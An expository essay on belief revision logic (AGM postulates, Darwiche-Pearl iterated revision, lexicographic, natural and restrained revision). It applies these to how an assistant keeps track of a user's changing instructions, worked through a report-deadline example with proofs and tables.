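# Epistemic states and rule sets: what an assistant must remember to revise its instructions coherently

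## What are a rule set, an epistemic state and a revision?

Belief revision is the branch of logic that studies how an agent should change what it accepts when it receives new information, especially information that contradicts something it already accepts. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) gave the subject its present form in *On the logic of theory change*, and logicians still call the theory AGM after their initials. Computer scientists needed such a theory for updating databases, and philosophers wanted one for the growth of scientific knowledge. The theory also came partly from the study of law, since Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier worked together on changes in legal codes (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Logic of Belief Revision*, 2006). Applying it to instructions is therefore more natural than the word "belief" suggests.

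An AI assistant that takes instructions from one person over many messages meets the same problem. Eventually a message amends the earlier ones, and the assistant has to work out which of them still hold. Suppose a user tells an assistant that a report goes out on Friday (p) and then that the report includes the full data table (q). Later the user writes that p and q can't both be done, but doesn't say which to drop. The assistant must then determine what its instructions are now.

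### Worlds, rule sets and bases

Two yes-or-no matters give four complete ways to carry out the task, which logicians call worlds. In the world pq, the report goes out on Friday with the full table. In p¬q it goes out on Friday without the table (¬ means "not"), in ¬pq it has the table but misses Friday, and in ¬p¬q it misses Friday and lacks the table. A statement picks out the worlds in which it is true, so p picks out pq and p¬q. The user's last message, in symbols ¬(p ∧ q), picks out every world except pq.

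A statement is a logical consequence of others if it is true in every world where all of them are true. For example, p and q together imply p ∧ q ("both") and also p ∨ q ("at least one of the two"). Logicians write Cn(A) for the set of all consequences of a collection of statements A. A belief set is a set of statements that contains all its own consequences, and it represents everything the agent currently accepts.

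We can apply the theory to instructions by replacing "believed" with "in force" and "more plausible" with "more in line with what was asked". The belief set then becomes a rule set, which contains the instructions now in force and everything that follows from them. Van Benthem and Liu's *Dynamic logic of preference upgrade* already treats a command as something that changes the current order among worlds, although people who apply AGM to norms have generally had to modify it.

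No person or machine draws all the consequences of what they accept. The philosopher Isaac Levi's answer is that a belief set contains what the agent is committed to, which may be more than the agent has in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts this reading, and it suits instructions well. If a user asks for at least one of the two things and then rules out Friday, the user has asked for the full table, even if no one has noticed.

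Belief sets are infinite, which makes them awkward to handle, but each one corresponds to exactly one set of worlds, those in which everything in it is true. Before the user has written anything, all four worlds are open, and adding instructions narrows them down. The rule set Cn({p}) corresponds to pq and p¬q, and Cn({p, q}) to pq alone. Four worlds form sixteen different sets, so the report example has sixteen possible rule sets. The empty set of worlds corresponds to the inconsistent rule set, which is useless because every statement follows from it. With a finite vocabulary, a single sentence can also sum up any belief set, as *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (2021) notes. For the rule set after the user's second message, that sentence is p ∧ q.

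A belief base, by contrast, is the finite list of statements that someone actually gave, before anyone draws consequences from them. Different bases can have the same consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two people. Abe holds p and q as basic beliefs, while Bob holds p and "p if and only if q". The same statements follow from both lists. Then both learn that p is false. Abe still believes q because it is on his list. Bob has kept "p if and only if q", so he concludes that q is false. Similarly, one user might ask for the report to go out on Friday and to include the table, while another asks for it to go out on Friday and to include the table if and only if it goes out that day. If the report can't go out on Friday, the first user still wants the table and the second does not.

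### What the AGM postulates settle

An agent revises a belief set K by a new statement φ when it accepts φ and keeps the resulting set consistent. Logicians write the result K * φ. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed methods for computing it, and also set out conditions that any reasonable method should meet, called the AGM postulates. Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, gives the motive as informational economy, the idea that an agent should not discard information unnecessarily because it is hard to obtain.

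Six of the postulates are basic. The outcome of a revision is again a belief set (closure). It contains the new statement (success). It is consistent unless the new statement contradicts itself (consistency), and it depends on what the new statement means and not on how someone happens to word it (extensionality). The remaining two, inclusion and vacuity, compare the outcome with what the agent would get by adding φ to the old set, removing nothing and drawing the consequences:

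Inclusion: K * φ ⊆ Cn(K ∪ {φ})

Vacuity: if ¬φ ∉ K, then Cn(K ∪ {φ}) ⊆ K * φ

Inclusion requires that the revised set contain only consequences of the old set and the input taken together, so the agent cannot add unrelated opinions. Vacuity requires the agent to keep all of those consequences when the input is consistent with the old set. Together, they imply that when there is no conflict, the agent revises by adding the input to the old set and drawing the consequences.

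The report example begins with two revisions of that kind. When the user asks for Friday, all four worlds are possible and p contradicts nothing in the rule set, so the worlds pq and p¬q remain. When the user then asks for the table, the rule set contains p but not ¬q. Vacuity requires the revision to keep p and add q, and inclusion prevents it from adding anything else. Only the world pq remains, and every revision method that satisfies the postulates gives this result.

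Now comes the message that both cannot be had. Its negation, p ∧ q, is in the rule set, so the condition in vacuity fails and that postulate has no bearing on the case. Inclusion holds trivially, because the old set together with the new message is inconsistent and everything follows from it. What remains is success, which keeps the outcome within the three worlds other than pq, and consistency, which means that at least one of the three must be left. Any selection will do, and there are seven:

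| Worlds left | Instructions then in force |
|---|---|
| p¬q | Send it on Friday without the full table |
| ¬pq | Include the full table and do not send it on Friday |
| ¬p¬q | Neither Friday nor the full table |
| p¬q, ¬pq | Exactly one of the two, without saying which |
| p¬q, ¬p¬q | No full table; Friday is open |
| ¬pq, ¬p¬q | Not on Friday; the table is open |
| p¬q, ¬pq, ¬p¬q | Only that both cannot be had |

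Some of these look perverse but violate none of the postulates. One assistant reacts to "you can't have both" by cancelling both instructions, although it could have kept one. Another, in the bottom row, forgets everything except the last message whenever there is a conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this second policy as an example of how little AGM protects against drastic losses.

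In the fourth row, neither p nor q survives, but "at least one of the two" does, although the user never said it. Gärdenfors gives a similar example of a database containing the statements that all European swans are white, that the bird in the trap is a swan, that it comes from Sweden and that Sweden is part of Europe. The bird turns out to be black. One of the four statements has to go, and logic alone does not determine which. If we drop the first, we must also decide which of its consequences to keep, for instance that all European swans except the one in the trap are white.

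Working on the base makes the second decision easier but does not settle it. Suppose the assistant holds the list {p, q}, removes just enough of it to make room for the new message, and strikes out both items if it cannot decide between them. It can then reach only three of the seven outcomes: Friday without the table, the table without Friday, or only the statement that both cannot be had. "At least one of the two" was never on the list, so it is lost when both items are struck out.

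AGM has two more postulates, the supplementary ones, about inputs that combine two statements. If ψ is consistent with what the agent accepts after revising by φ, then revising by "φ and ψ" gives the same result as revising by φ and then simply adding ψ. Suppose an assistant would respond to "not both" by keeping Friday and dropping the table. If the user had written "exactly one of the two" instead, the assistant would still have to keep Friday and drop the table. The supplementary postulates thus link the agent's choices under different inputs, but they don't determine which choices it makes. All seven rows of the table remain available, because one can always rank the worlds in the chosen row directly behind pq and use that ranking for every revision of the rule set.

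Friedman and Halpern discuss this conflict, between p ∧ q and the news that one of p and q is false, in *Belief Revision*. They argue that an agent who believes p more strongly than q will keep p, and that an agent with the opposite strengths will keep q. They give the results as the consequences of p and the consequences of q, but by success the agent also accepts the news, so the full results are p ∧ ¬q and ¬p ∧ q, the first two rows of the table. No sentence of ordinary propositional logic expresses that an agent believes p more strongly than q, so the belief set cannot contain this information. Gärdenfors doesn't regard the gap as a defect, and thinks it would be a mistake to expect purely logical conditions to determine a revision.

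Another objection is that the postulates describe a rational agent, so actual cases may well depart from them, as *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (2026) points out. Success is the most disputed postulate. Friedman and Halpern imagine a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones, drops a heavy textbook and a light novel from the tower of Pisa, and sees them land together. This one experiment will probably not change the scientist's mind. Success is plausible only once the agent has decided to accept the input, and the theory assumes that decision has already been made. For an assistant, the corresponding decision is whether a message counts as an instruction, and in the report example the user's messages plainly do.

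### The epistemic state

Something other than the rule set, then, has to pick a row of the table. In AGM this is usually an ordering of the agent's beliefs by how firmly she holds them, which is enough for a single revision. *Belief Revision I* (Huber 2014) shows with an example why it isn't enough for a second. Sophia expects rain on Tuesday and sun on Wednesday, and she also believes that weather forecasts never go wrong. She hears that the forecast is for rain on both days. Of the beliefs in conflict, she holds the one about a sunny Wednesday least firmly, so she gives it up. Then Tuesday turns out sunny. She now has to give up either her belief that she heard the forecast correctly or her belief that forecasts are always reliable, depending on which she holds less firmly. AGM doesn't determine which, because her ordering belonged to the old belief set, and the first revision produced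 a new belief set without a new ordering.

The remedy is for a revision to start from and produce the same kind of object. Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, found the AGM postulates too weak to exclude improper responses to a series of observations, and restated the theory in terms of epistemic states. An epistemic state is the belief set together with whatever else determines how future inputs will change it. *Iterated belief revision* (2025) describes it as "not only what is believed, also how it changes." Booth and Meyer (2011), in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, say it contains, besides the beliefs, all the information needed for coherent reasoning, including the revision strategy the agent intends to use at the time.

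Darwiche and Pearl deliberately left open what an epistemic state is made of. It could be an ordering of worlds, or a list of every message received so far. According to *Iterated Belief Change, Computationally* (2022), their framework assumes only that each state E determines a belief set, Bel(E). A revision takes a state and an input φ and returns a new state, E * φ, which the next input can revise.

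*Expressiveness of Epistemic Spaces for Iterated Belief Change Operators* (Schwind, Konieczny and Pino Pérez, 2026) uses a slightly more general form of the same idea. It starts from any non-empty set of states and a map that assigns beliefs to each. It then treats a state as a black box that takes a sequence of inputs and returns the beliefs the agent holds at the end. The state's internal structure matters to the theory only through its effect on those beliefs.

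The postulates carry over with small changes. Inclusion becomes Bel(E * φ) ⊆ Cn(Bel(E) ∪ {φ}), and vacuity changes in the same way. An input can then change the state without changing the beliefs. Friedman and Halpern give an example that fits the report. Suppose that Friday (p) and the table (q) are both in force, and that the table matters more. If the user writes that it's impossible to have both, the assistant keeps the table. But suppose the user had first repeated that the report goes out on Friday. The repetition adds nothing to the rule set, which already contained p, but it may move p above q in priority. If it does, the assistant keeps Friday and drops the table when the user writes that it's impossible to have both.

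The original notation K * φ makes the outcome depend only on the belief set and the input, so it cannot represent two states that share a belief set but are revised differently by the same input. Gärdenfors admitted that this was a strong assumption, because the available information often does not single out one revision. Darwiche and Pearl dropped it. Their version requires the same input to revise two states in the same way only if the states themselves are identical, not whenever their belief sets are.

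## Why does the current rule set not settle the next revision?

Suppose two users each give an assistant instructions for a report. User A first asks for it to go out on Friday (p), and user B first asks for it to include the full data table (q). Each then asks for both (p ∧ q). Later, each writes that the report can't meet both requests, ¬(p ∧ q).

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| In force after the first message | Friday; the table is open | The table; Friday is open |
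| In force after the second message | Friday and the table | Friday and the table |
| What should be in force after the third | Friday without the table | The table, and not on Friday |

After the second message, the two users have the same rule set, Cn({p, q}), and their third messages are also the same, but the sensible responses differ. A wanted the report on Friday before the table came up, then asked for both, then withdrew the combination. A's request for Friday still stands, so the assistant should drop the table. By the same reasoning, it should keep the table for B and drop Friday. An assistant that remembers only the rules in force after the second message can't tell A from B, so it will respond to both in the same way and get at least one of them wrong.

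So far this is only an intuition about two invented users. One of Darwiche and Pearl's postulates states it as a rule, which makes a proof possible.

### Four postulates on two revisions in a row

Darwiche and Pearl first stated their postulates for belief sets in 1994. K * ψ * φ is the result of revising a belief set K by ψ and then by φ.

C1: If φ implies ψ, then K * ψ * φ = K * φ.

C2: If φ implies ¬ψ, then K * ψ * φ = K * φ.

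C3: If ψ ∈ K * φ, then ψ ∈ K * ψ * φ.

C4: If ¬ψ ∉ K * φ, then ¬ψ ∉ K * ψ * φ.

C1 concerns a vague message followed by a more specific one. If a user writes "on Friday" and then "on Friday, and with the full table", the resulting rule set should be the one that the second message alone would have produced. C2 concerns a message that the next one contradicts. The agent should end with the beliefs that the later message alone would have produced.

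C3 and C4 protect the earlier message. If "no table" on its own would leave Friday in force, then by C3 Friday must also be in force when the user writes "on Friday" just before "no table". C4 is the corresponding condition for rejection: if φ alone would not make the agent reject ψ, then the agent must not reject ψ after hearing ψ and then φ. Booth and Meyer describe this as the requirement that no input act as its own defeater.

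Friedman and Halpern explain in their critique that the postulates rest on the idea that an input should not change how two worlds compare if both fit the input, or if neither does. User A's second message shows why this idea is appealing. A asks for the world pq and doesn't distinguish between the other three, so the assistant has no reason to reconsider how those three compare. Before the message, p¬q was better than ¬pq and ¬p¬q because A had asked for Friday. It should still be better afterwards, which makes it the best world left once A rules out pq.

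### The proof

Suppose revision is a function of the belief set and the input, and satisfies inclusion, vacuity and C2. After their first messages, the two users have rule sets Cn({p}) and Cn({q}).

1. Neither rule set excludes p ∧ q. By inclusion and vacuity the assistant simply adds the second message, so Cn({p}) * (p ∧ q) = Cn({p, q}) and Cn({q}) * (p ∧ q) = Cn({p, q}).
2. Neither rule set excludes ¬(p ∧ q) either. If that message had come second, the assistant would have added it in the same way, so Cn({p}) * ¬(p ∧ q) = Cn({p, ¬q}) and Cn({q}) * ¬(p ∧ q) = Cn({¬p, q}).
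3. The third message contradicts the second, so by C2 the second leaves no trace. For user A, Cn({p}) * (p ∧ q) * ¬(p ∧ q) = Cn({p, ¬q}). For user B, Cn({q}) * (p ∧ q) * ¬(p ∧ q) = Cn({¬p, q}).
4. By step 1, both of these revisions are revisions of Cn({p, q}) by ¬(p ∧ q). A function has only one value for given arguments, but here it would need two, one with Friday and one without.

So no such function exists, provided the language has two statements that are logically independent of each other. The proof doesn't use success, consistency or the supplementary postulates.

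Freund and Lehmann (1994), in *Belief revision and rational inference*, proved the same incompatibility using a contradictory input. An agent that accepts a contradiction then accepts every statement, by closure and success, whatever it believed before. Suppose it next receives a tautology. A tautology implies the negation of any contradiction, so by C2 the agent must end up with the beliefs it would have had if it had received only the tautology. By inclusion and vacuity, a tautology alone changes nothing in a consistent belief set. The agent would therefore have to return from the one inconsistent belief set to whichever consistent belief set it started with, which is possible only if all consistent belief sets are the same.

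Banning contradictions as inputs would block this proof but would not save C2, because every message and every rule set in the two users' histories is consistent. It is still fair to be suspicious of the proof, since nobody instructs an assistant to bring about a contradiction. Friedman and Halpern ask in what sense anyone could learn one, and they note that Darwiche and Pearl's own example of a revision method doesn't accept contradictions as inputs.

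### From belief sets to states

Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2019), in *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision*, recount how the inconsistency led Darwiche and Pearl to modify their proposal. The 1997 version keeps C2 but revises epistemic states, and only identical states have to be revised alike:

If E = F and φ is equivalent to ψ, then Bel(E * φ) = Bel(F * ψ).

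C2 becomes: if φ implies ¬ψ, then Bel(E * ψ * φ) = Bel(E * φ).

The first three steps of the proof still hold. After the second message the two users' states yield the same rule set, and after the third they yield different ones. But step 4 relied on a requirement that the assistant treat the states alike because their rule sets were alike, and that requirement no longer applies. The steps that once led to a contradiction now prove that the two states differ. After the second message, the assistant must therefore still hold some information from the first that no longer appears in the rule set. A ranking of the four worlds would be enough to store this information.

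In 1994, Darwiche and Pearl offered an example that met all their postulates, but Freund and Lehmann proved that no example could. Friedman and Halpern use the distinction between epistemic states and belief sets to explain how both sides could have been right. The example revised a numerical ranking of worlds, which is a state, while the proof was about belief sets.

The condition on identical states may be too weak. Booth and Meyer consider an agent that believes only p ∨ q and then receives either p or the equivalent ¬¬p. The belief set is Cn({p}) in both cases, as the condition requires, but the states may still differ. If the agent then learns ¬p, it may conclude q in one case and ¬q in the other. Similarly, when Friday is cancelled, an assistant might include the table if the user had written "send it on Friday" but leave it out if the user had written "don't fail to send it on Friday".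 C2 excludes this example, but Booth and Meyer note that C1 to C4 together don't exclude every such case. They require instead that identical states still yield the same beliefs after two rounds of equivalent inputs, and suspect that Darwiche and Pearl intended this.

### What belief sets still allow

An agent can still revise belief sets repeatedly. Functions on belief sets that satisfy all the AGM postulates are easy to construct. One way is to assign each consistent belief set a ranking of worlds that puts the worlds compatible with that set first, and to revise by taking the highest-ranked worlds that fit the input. The result is another belief set with its own assigned ranking, so the process can continue indefinitely.

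No function on belief sets can give A and B different answers. One such function, which discards everything except the last message when there is a conflict, leaves both users with only the fact that they can't have both Friday and the table. Dalal's operator, which changes the answers to as few yes-or-no questions as possible, leaves both with an instruction to do exactly one of the two, without specifying which. Other functions would give both users Friday, or give both the table.

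Freund and Lehmann accepted this limit and asked which further postulate suits revision of belief sets. Their answer, which they call K\*9, is:

If ¬φ ∈ K and ¬φ ∈ K′, then K * φ = K′ * φ.

When an input conflicts with its beliefs, the agent's new beliefs depend only on the input. The agent has fixed defaults about what normally goes with what. If an input fits its beliefs, the agent adds it. Otherwise, it discards all its beliefs and starts again from the input and the defaults that apply to it. Freund and Lehmann imagine someone who expects rain in both Paris and Orléans and then learns that the sky over Paris is cloudless. If Orléans is normally dry when Paris is cloudless, this person should now expect no rain in either city, because keeping the old belief about Orléans would mean giving up the default.

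K\*9 is consistent with AGM, and together they imply C1, C3, C4, and C2 except when φ fits the agent's original beliefs and conflicts only with the message that came in between. User A's history is such a case, because "not both" fits the rule set that contains only Friday but conflicts with the one that contains Friday and the table. Belief sets can therefore satisfy every AGM postulate and all four of Darwiche and Pearl's, except for C2 in this one case.

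K\*9 works badly in the report example. Suppose the assistant ranks deadlines above contents by default. When the users write that they can't have both, it correctly keeps Friday for A but wrongly keeps it for B too. K\*9 can also remove instructions unrelated to the conflict. Suppose A had asked for the report in French and B had asked for it not to be in French. The message "not both" conflicts with each rule set, so K\*9 requires the same outcome for both users, and at least one of them loses the language instruction although nobody objected to it. Freund and Lehmann acknowledge that their postulate conflicts with keeping as many old beliefs as possible, but reply that no policy can do that in every case.

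Darwiche and Pearl's best-known example shows the same weakness. We see a strange animal that appears to be a bird. As it comes closer, we see that it is red, so we believe that it is a red bird. An expert then examines it and says that it isn't a bird. Surely we should still believe that it is red. But because the expert's statement conflicts with our beliefs, K\*9 makes us start afresh from "not a bird", and we lose the belief that the animal is red unless we assume by default that other animals are red.

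The red bird counts against starting afresh, but it doesn't count against belief sets as such. Dalal's operator works on belief sets and keeps the animal red, because it changes only whether the animal is a bird. Nor is a richer state any guarantee of success. Darwiche and Pearl directed the example at natural revision, the method of Craig Boutilier, which moves only the best worlds that fit the input to the front of a ranking. Natural revision satisfies C1 to C4 and still forgets that the animal is red. To exclude such cases, Booth and Meyer, and independently Jin and Thielscher, propose a stronger condition in place of C3 and C4:

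If ¬ψ ∉ Bel(E * φ), then ψ ∈ Bel(E * ψ * φ).

Hearing from the expert that the animal isn't a bird would not, by itself, have made us deny that it is red. So if we see that it is red just before the expert tells us this, we must keep believing that it is red.

### Does the method of revision change?

Freund and Lehmann trace the whole dispute to two ways of thinking about repeated revision. On the static view, which they attribute to AGM, the agent has one method for revising any belief set. New information changes the beliefs but not the method, so two revisions in a row need no special theory. Freund and Lehmann compare the agent to a physicist who revises a theory after an experiment. The result may overturn the theory, but it will hardly change the physicist's principles for deciding what to keep. Those principles must have come from experience too, but Freund and Lehmann think they change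 much more slowly.

On the dynamic view, the agent starts with a belief set and a method for revising only that set. Each input changes both. After receiving φ and ψ, an agent can therefore hold the same beliefs it started with and still respond to the next input differently than it would have at the start. Freund and Lehmann conclude that the two views are incompatible and that AGM is probably the wrong framework for studying iterated revision.

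Friedman and Halpern reply that "dynamic" is a misnomer. If revision takes a state and an input and returns a state, then the method never changes. It only appears to change if one ignores everything in the state except the belief set. For example, an assistant can run the same program on every message from A and B and still respond differently to the last one if it has stored different things about them.

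The reply seems right, but it is mostly about how to describe the situation. Freund and Lehmann's comparison with the physicist still matters for an assistant, because some principles for resolving conflicts are the same for every user, and a designer can fix those in advance. But the assistant learns from the users' messages that Friday matters more than the table to A and less to B, and it has to store that information somewhere.

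### Could the rule set contain the missing information?

Perhaps the rule set itself could include which request to keep. After two messages, A's rule set might contain "if told that both can't be had, keep Friday", and B's might contain "if told that both can't be had, keep the table". The rule sets would then differ, and the proof would no longer apply.

The conditional φ > ψ means "if told φ, accept ψ". Such conditionals are useful only if they correctly describe what the agent will do. Under this requirement, which philosophers call the Ramsey test, φ > ψ is in K exactly when ψ is in K * φ. In 1986 Gärdenfors proved that the Ramsey test and the AGM postulates can hold together only in trivial cases, where no belief set leaves enough questions open for a conflict to arise. The report example shows how the argument works.

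Suppose the user has said nothing about Friday or the table, and then asks for Friday. If the next message were "not both", it would be consistent with the rule set, so by vacuity Friday would stay. By the Ramsey test, the rule set now contains ¬(p ∧ q) > p. The user then asks for the table, which conflicts with nothing in the rule set, so vacuity requires the assistant to keep everything in it, including the new conditional. Had the user asked for the table first and Friday second, the rule set would contain ¬(p ∧ q) > q for the same reason. By inclusion and vacuity, both orders produce the same rule set, which consists of the original rule set, p, q, and everything that follows from them together.

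The rule set must therefore contain both conditionals. When the user writes "not both", the Ramsey test requires the assistant to keep Friday and the table, while the success postulate requires it to accept that it can't keep both. The consistency postulate forbids this contradiction. In general, the Ramsey test implies that starting with additional beliefs never removes any belief from the result of a revision. Freund and Lehmann give a short proof that no revision can have this property and also satisfy vacuity and consistency.

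The Vacuity postulate causes the problem here. A new request that is compatible with the earlier ones is no reason to drop any of them, but it may well be a reason to drop a prediction about how the assistant will resolve a future conflict. When the user had asked only for Friday, it was obvious that the request for Friday would survive the message "not both", but this is no longer obvious once the user has also asked for the table.

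Friedman and Halpern (1994), in *Conditional Logics of Belief Change*, avoid the triviality result by using two languages. The ordinary language expresses the agent's beliefs about the world and everything it can learn. Conditionals belong to a separate language that describes the agent's state, and vacuity doesn't require the agent to keep them. The conditionals can be nested, as in "if told φ, then if told ψ, accept χ", because a single layer covers only the next message. Friedman and Halpern prove that all these conditionals together determine what the agent will believe after any sequence of inputs.

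Conditionals can thus record the information that distinguishes A from B, provided the assistant doesn't treat them as further rules subject to the AGM postulates. They then serve as a written record of the epistemic state.

### Is C2 acceptable?

The proof depends on C2, which has many critics. Stalnaker, in a 2009 paper also called *Iterated belief revision*, treats Darwiche and Pearl's theory as an example of a flawed construction. *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* accepts C3 and C4 but judges C1 and C2 too strong, and proposes weaker conditions in place of C2. Friedman and Halpern point out that if an agent only ever learns what is true, C2 never applies, since no two inputs contradict each other. That can't settle the dispute over C2 for instructions, because users change their minds and may contradict what they said earlier.

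Aravanis and colleagues prove that C2 conflicts with Rohit Parikh's principle of relevance, under which, if an agent's beliefs divide into separate subjects, news about one subject should not affect beliefs about another. To apply their proof to the report, suppose the instructions to send it on Friday and to include the table are both in force. The user writes "not on Friday, but do include the table", and then "leave out the table". By relevance, the last message affects only the table, so the report still shouldn't go out on Friday. But the last message contradicts the one before it, which asked for the table, so C2 requires the assistant to proceed as if it had never received that earlier message, and the report is due on Friday again.

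No user would want this. It happens because the assistant treats "not on Friday, but do include the table" as a single instruction that must be kept or dropped whole. If the assistant records it as two instructions, "leave out the table" contradicts only one of them, and C2 no longer brings Friday back. But recording "on Friday, and with the full table" as two instructions also undoes the argument about A and B, because "not both" contradicts neither instruction by itself. C2 is implausible when the user takes back part of a message, but the proof needs it only when the user takes back a whole message, as A and B do, and there it is plausible.

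Berger, Lehmann and Schlechta (1999), in *Preferred History Semantics for Iterated Updates*, reject the verdict on A and B. They study an agent who receives reliable reports about a changing world. In their theory, if one report implies the report just before it, deleting the earlier report makes no difference to anything the agent will ever believe. This is stronger than C1, which concerns only the beliefs held immediately afterwards. In both A and B, the second message implies the first. Deleting the first messages leaves identical histories, so A and B must get the same answer. Whether that is right depends on what a user means by "on Friday, and with the full table" after asking for Friday. If the message is a new brief that replaces the old one, Berger and colleagues are right about A and B. If it adds the table to the existing request for Friday, C2 gives the better answer.

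Even so, Berger and colleagues deny that the current beliefs are enough, and they use a different pair of histories to show it. One agent learns p, then q, then that p and q aren't both true. Another learns q, then p, then the same. Both believe p and q before the last message, but each should keep the one it learned later, so the first should keep q and the second should keep p. C1 to C4 don't apply to this pair, since "not both" neither implies nor contradicts q on its own, and would lead an agent who believes only p to reject q. A preference for recent information is enough to produce the contradiction, because a function of the belief set would again have to revise Cn({p, q}) by ¬(p ∧ q) in two different ways.

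## What does an ordering of possibilities add, and when are numerical ranks needed?

Users A and B have the same rule set after two messages, so an assistant needs some further record to respond to them differently. In most theories of repeated revision, that record is an ordering of all the worlds from most to least plausible, with ties allowed. Logicians call it a total preorder. In symbols, w ≺ v means that w is strictly more plausible than v, w ~ v means that they are tied, and w ≼ v means that w is at least as plausible as v. User A's ordering after two messages might be:

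pq ≺ p¬q ≺ ¬pq ~ ¬p¬q

The first world in the ordering gives the current rule set, which consists of Friday and the table. The rest of the ordering determines what the assistant falls back on if that world is no longer available. In user B's ordering, ¬pq would come second.

### From responses to an ordering

Any agent that satisfies the AGM postulates for epistemic states behaves as if it had such an ordering. Darwiche and Pearl proved this by a theorem similar to one that Katsuno and Mendelzon had proved for belief sets, as Booth and Meyer recount. According to this representation theorem, a method of revision satisfies the postulates exactly when every state E has a total preorder ≼ with two properties. The worlds compatible with Bel(E) are the ones in front, and revising by φ selects the most plausible worlds in which φ is true:

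worlds of Bel(E * φ) = min(worlds of φ, ≼)

Booth and Meyer allow only consistent inputs, since a contradiction has no worlds to select from.

We can work out the ordering from how the agent revises its beliefs. To compare worlds w and v, we revise the state by a statement true only in those two. Success and consistency guarantee that the revised beliefs allow at least one of them. If they allow only w, then w ≺ v, and if they allow both, w and v are tied.

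The supplementary postulates rule out cycles. Suppose w survives against v, v survives against u, and we revise by a statement true in exactly these three worlds. If v survived but w didn't, then narrowing the input to w and v would leave only v, which contradicts the first comparison. If only u survived, then narrowing the input to v and u would leave only u, which contradicts the second. So w survives among the three, and therefore also when the input is narrowed to w and u.

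The agent doesn't have to store the ordering explicitly. An assistant that stores only a list of messages also has one if its responses satisfy the postulates. But the theorem covers only the next message, so the agent still needs a rule for updating the ordering after each message.

### What C1 to C4 require of the new ordering

Darwiche and Pearl's four postulates restrict that rule. Let ≼ be the ordering before the agent revises by ψ, and ≼′ the ordering afterwards. Given the AGM postulates for states, each of C1 to C4 is equivalent to one condition on the two orderings:

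CR1: If ψ is true in both w and v, then w ≼′ v exactly when w ≼ v.

CR2: If ψ is false in both w and v, then w ≼′ v exactly when w ≼ v.

CR3: If ψ is true in w and false in v, and w ≺ v, then w ≺′ v.

CR4: If ψ is true in w and false in v, and w ≼ v, then w ≼′ v.

The two-world inputs show why CR1 follows from C1. Suppose ψ is true in both w and v, and φ is true only in those two worlds. Then φ implies ψ, so by C1 the agent ends up with the same beliefs whether it learns ψ and then φ, or φ alone. Learning ψ therefore cannot change how the two worlds compare. If ψ is instead false in both worlds, the same argument derives CR2 from C2.

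A revision is thus like a card shuffle. The worlds that fit the input form one pile, the rest form another, and each pile keeps its internal order. The agent decides only how to interleave the piles, and no world that fits the input may fall relative to one that doesn't. Under Booth and Meyer's stronger condition, which protects the belief that the bird is red, a world that fits the input must also end up strictly ahead of any world that doesn't fit and was previously tied with it.

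### Lexicographic and natural revision

Lexicographic revision is the simplest way to combine the worlds that fit the input with those that don't. It puts every world that fits ahead of every world that doesn't, and keeps the old order within each group. Suppose all four worlds are tied before the two users write anything.

| After the message | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| First (p from A, q from B) | pq ~ p¬q ≺ ¬pq ~ ¬p¬q | pq ~ ¬pq ≺ p¬q ~ ¬p¬q |
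| Second (p ∧ q) | pq ≺ p¬q ≺ ¬pq ~ ¬p¬q | pq ≺ ¬pq ≺ p¬q ~ ¬p¬q |
| Third (¬(p ∧ q)) | p¬q ≺ ¬pq ~ ¬p¬q ≺ pq | ¬pq ≺ p¬q ~ ¬p¬q ≺ pq |

After the second message, the same world ranks first for both users, but a different world ranks second for each. The third message moves pq to last place, and the assistant correctly keeps Friday for A and the table for B.

Natural revision, which moves only the most plausible worlds that fit the input to the front, gives A and B the same answers as lexicographic revision, but after the third message it leaves pq in second place. In fact, C1 to C4 allow exactly three orderings for user A at this point. The three worlds that fit "not both" must keep their order, with p¬q alone in front, so the assistant can choose only where to put pq. Its choice matters if A then writes "do include the table":

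| A's ordering after "not both" | In force after "include the table" |
|---|---|
| p¬q ≺ pq ≺ ¬pq ~ ¬p¬q (natural) | Friday and the table |
| p¬q ≺ pq ~ ¬pq ~ ¬p¬q | The table; Friday is open |
| p¬q ≺ ¬pq ~ ¬p¬q ≺ pq (lexicographic) | The table, and not on Friday |

The first outcome is wrong, because A has just said that both can't be had. But all three orderings satisfy every postulate so far, including Booth and Meyer's stronger condition, since pq was ahead of all other worlds before the third message and no tie was involved.

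Meng, Long and colleagues (2025), in *On Definite Iterated Belief Revision with Belief Algebras*, regard this latitude as a practical defect. They imagine several agents who manage a city's traffic, start with the same beliefs and receive the same news. If the agents revise by different permissible rules, their beliefs diverge and the traffic may become chaotic. Meng and colleagues compare sets of worlds instead of single worlds, represent new evidence in the same way, and add enough postulates to determine a unique result.

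Natural revision also causes unnecessary forgetting, as in the red-bird example. Friedman and Halpern describe what happens when each message so far was compatible with what the agent accepted when it arrived, but the next one isn't. The agent goes back to the last point at which the new message would have been compatible, and behaves as if it had received nothing in between. So if a user asks for Friday, then for the table, and then cancels Friday, the assistant forgets the request for the table too. Lexicographic revision keeps that request because it puts ¬pq ahead of ¬p¬q, and cancelling Friday doesn't change their order.

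Booth and Meyer prove that, among all rules that satisfy C1 to C4, natural revision changes the ordering least and lexicographic revision changes it most. They think lexicographic revision goes too far, and give an example from a wildlife park. We clearly see a red creature in the distance. A local tells us that if it is red, it is a bird. When it comes closer, we see that it isn't a bird. Lexicographic revision favours the local's remark over our earlier observation, so we conclude that the creature isn't red.

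Their alternative, restrained revision, does what natural revision does and also breaks every tie between a world that fits the input and one that doesn't by favouring the one that fits. With this method, we continue to believe the creature is red. It also retains the table when the user cancels Friday. But it makes the same mistake as natural revision with user A's fourth message, because there were no ties to break.

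Darwiche and Pearl had considered and rejected a principle that restrained revision satisfies, because of a hypothetical murder case. In it, we first believe that exactly one of John and Mary is the killer. We then get persuasive evidence that John did it, followed by equally persuasive evidence that Mary did. Darwiche and Pearl think we should conclude that both did it. Lexicographic revision gives that result, while under restrained revision we conclude that only Mary did it.

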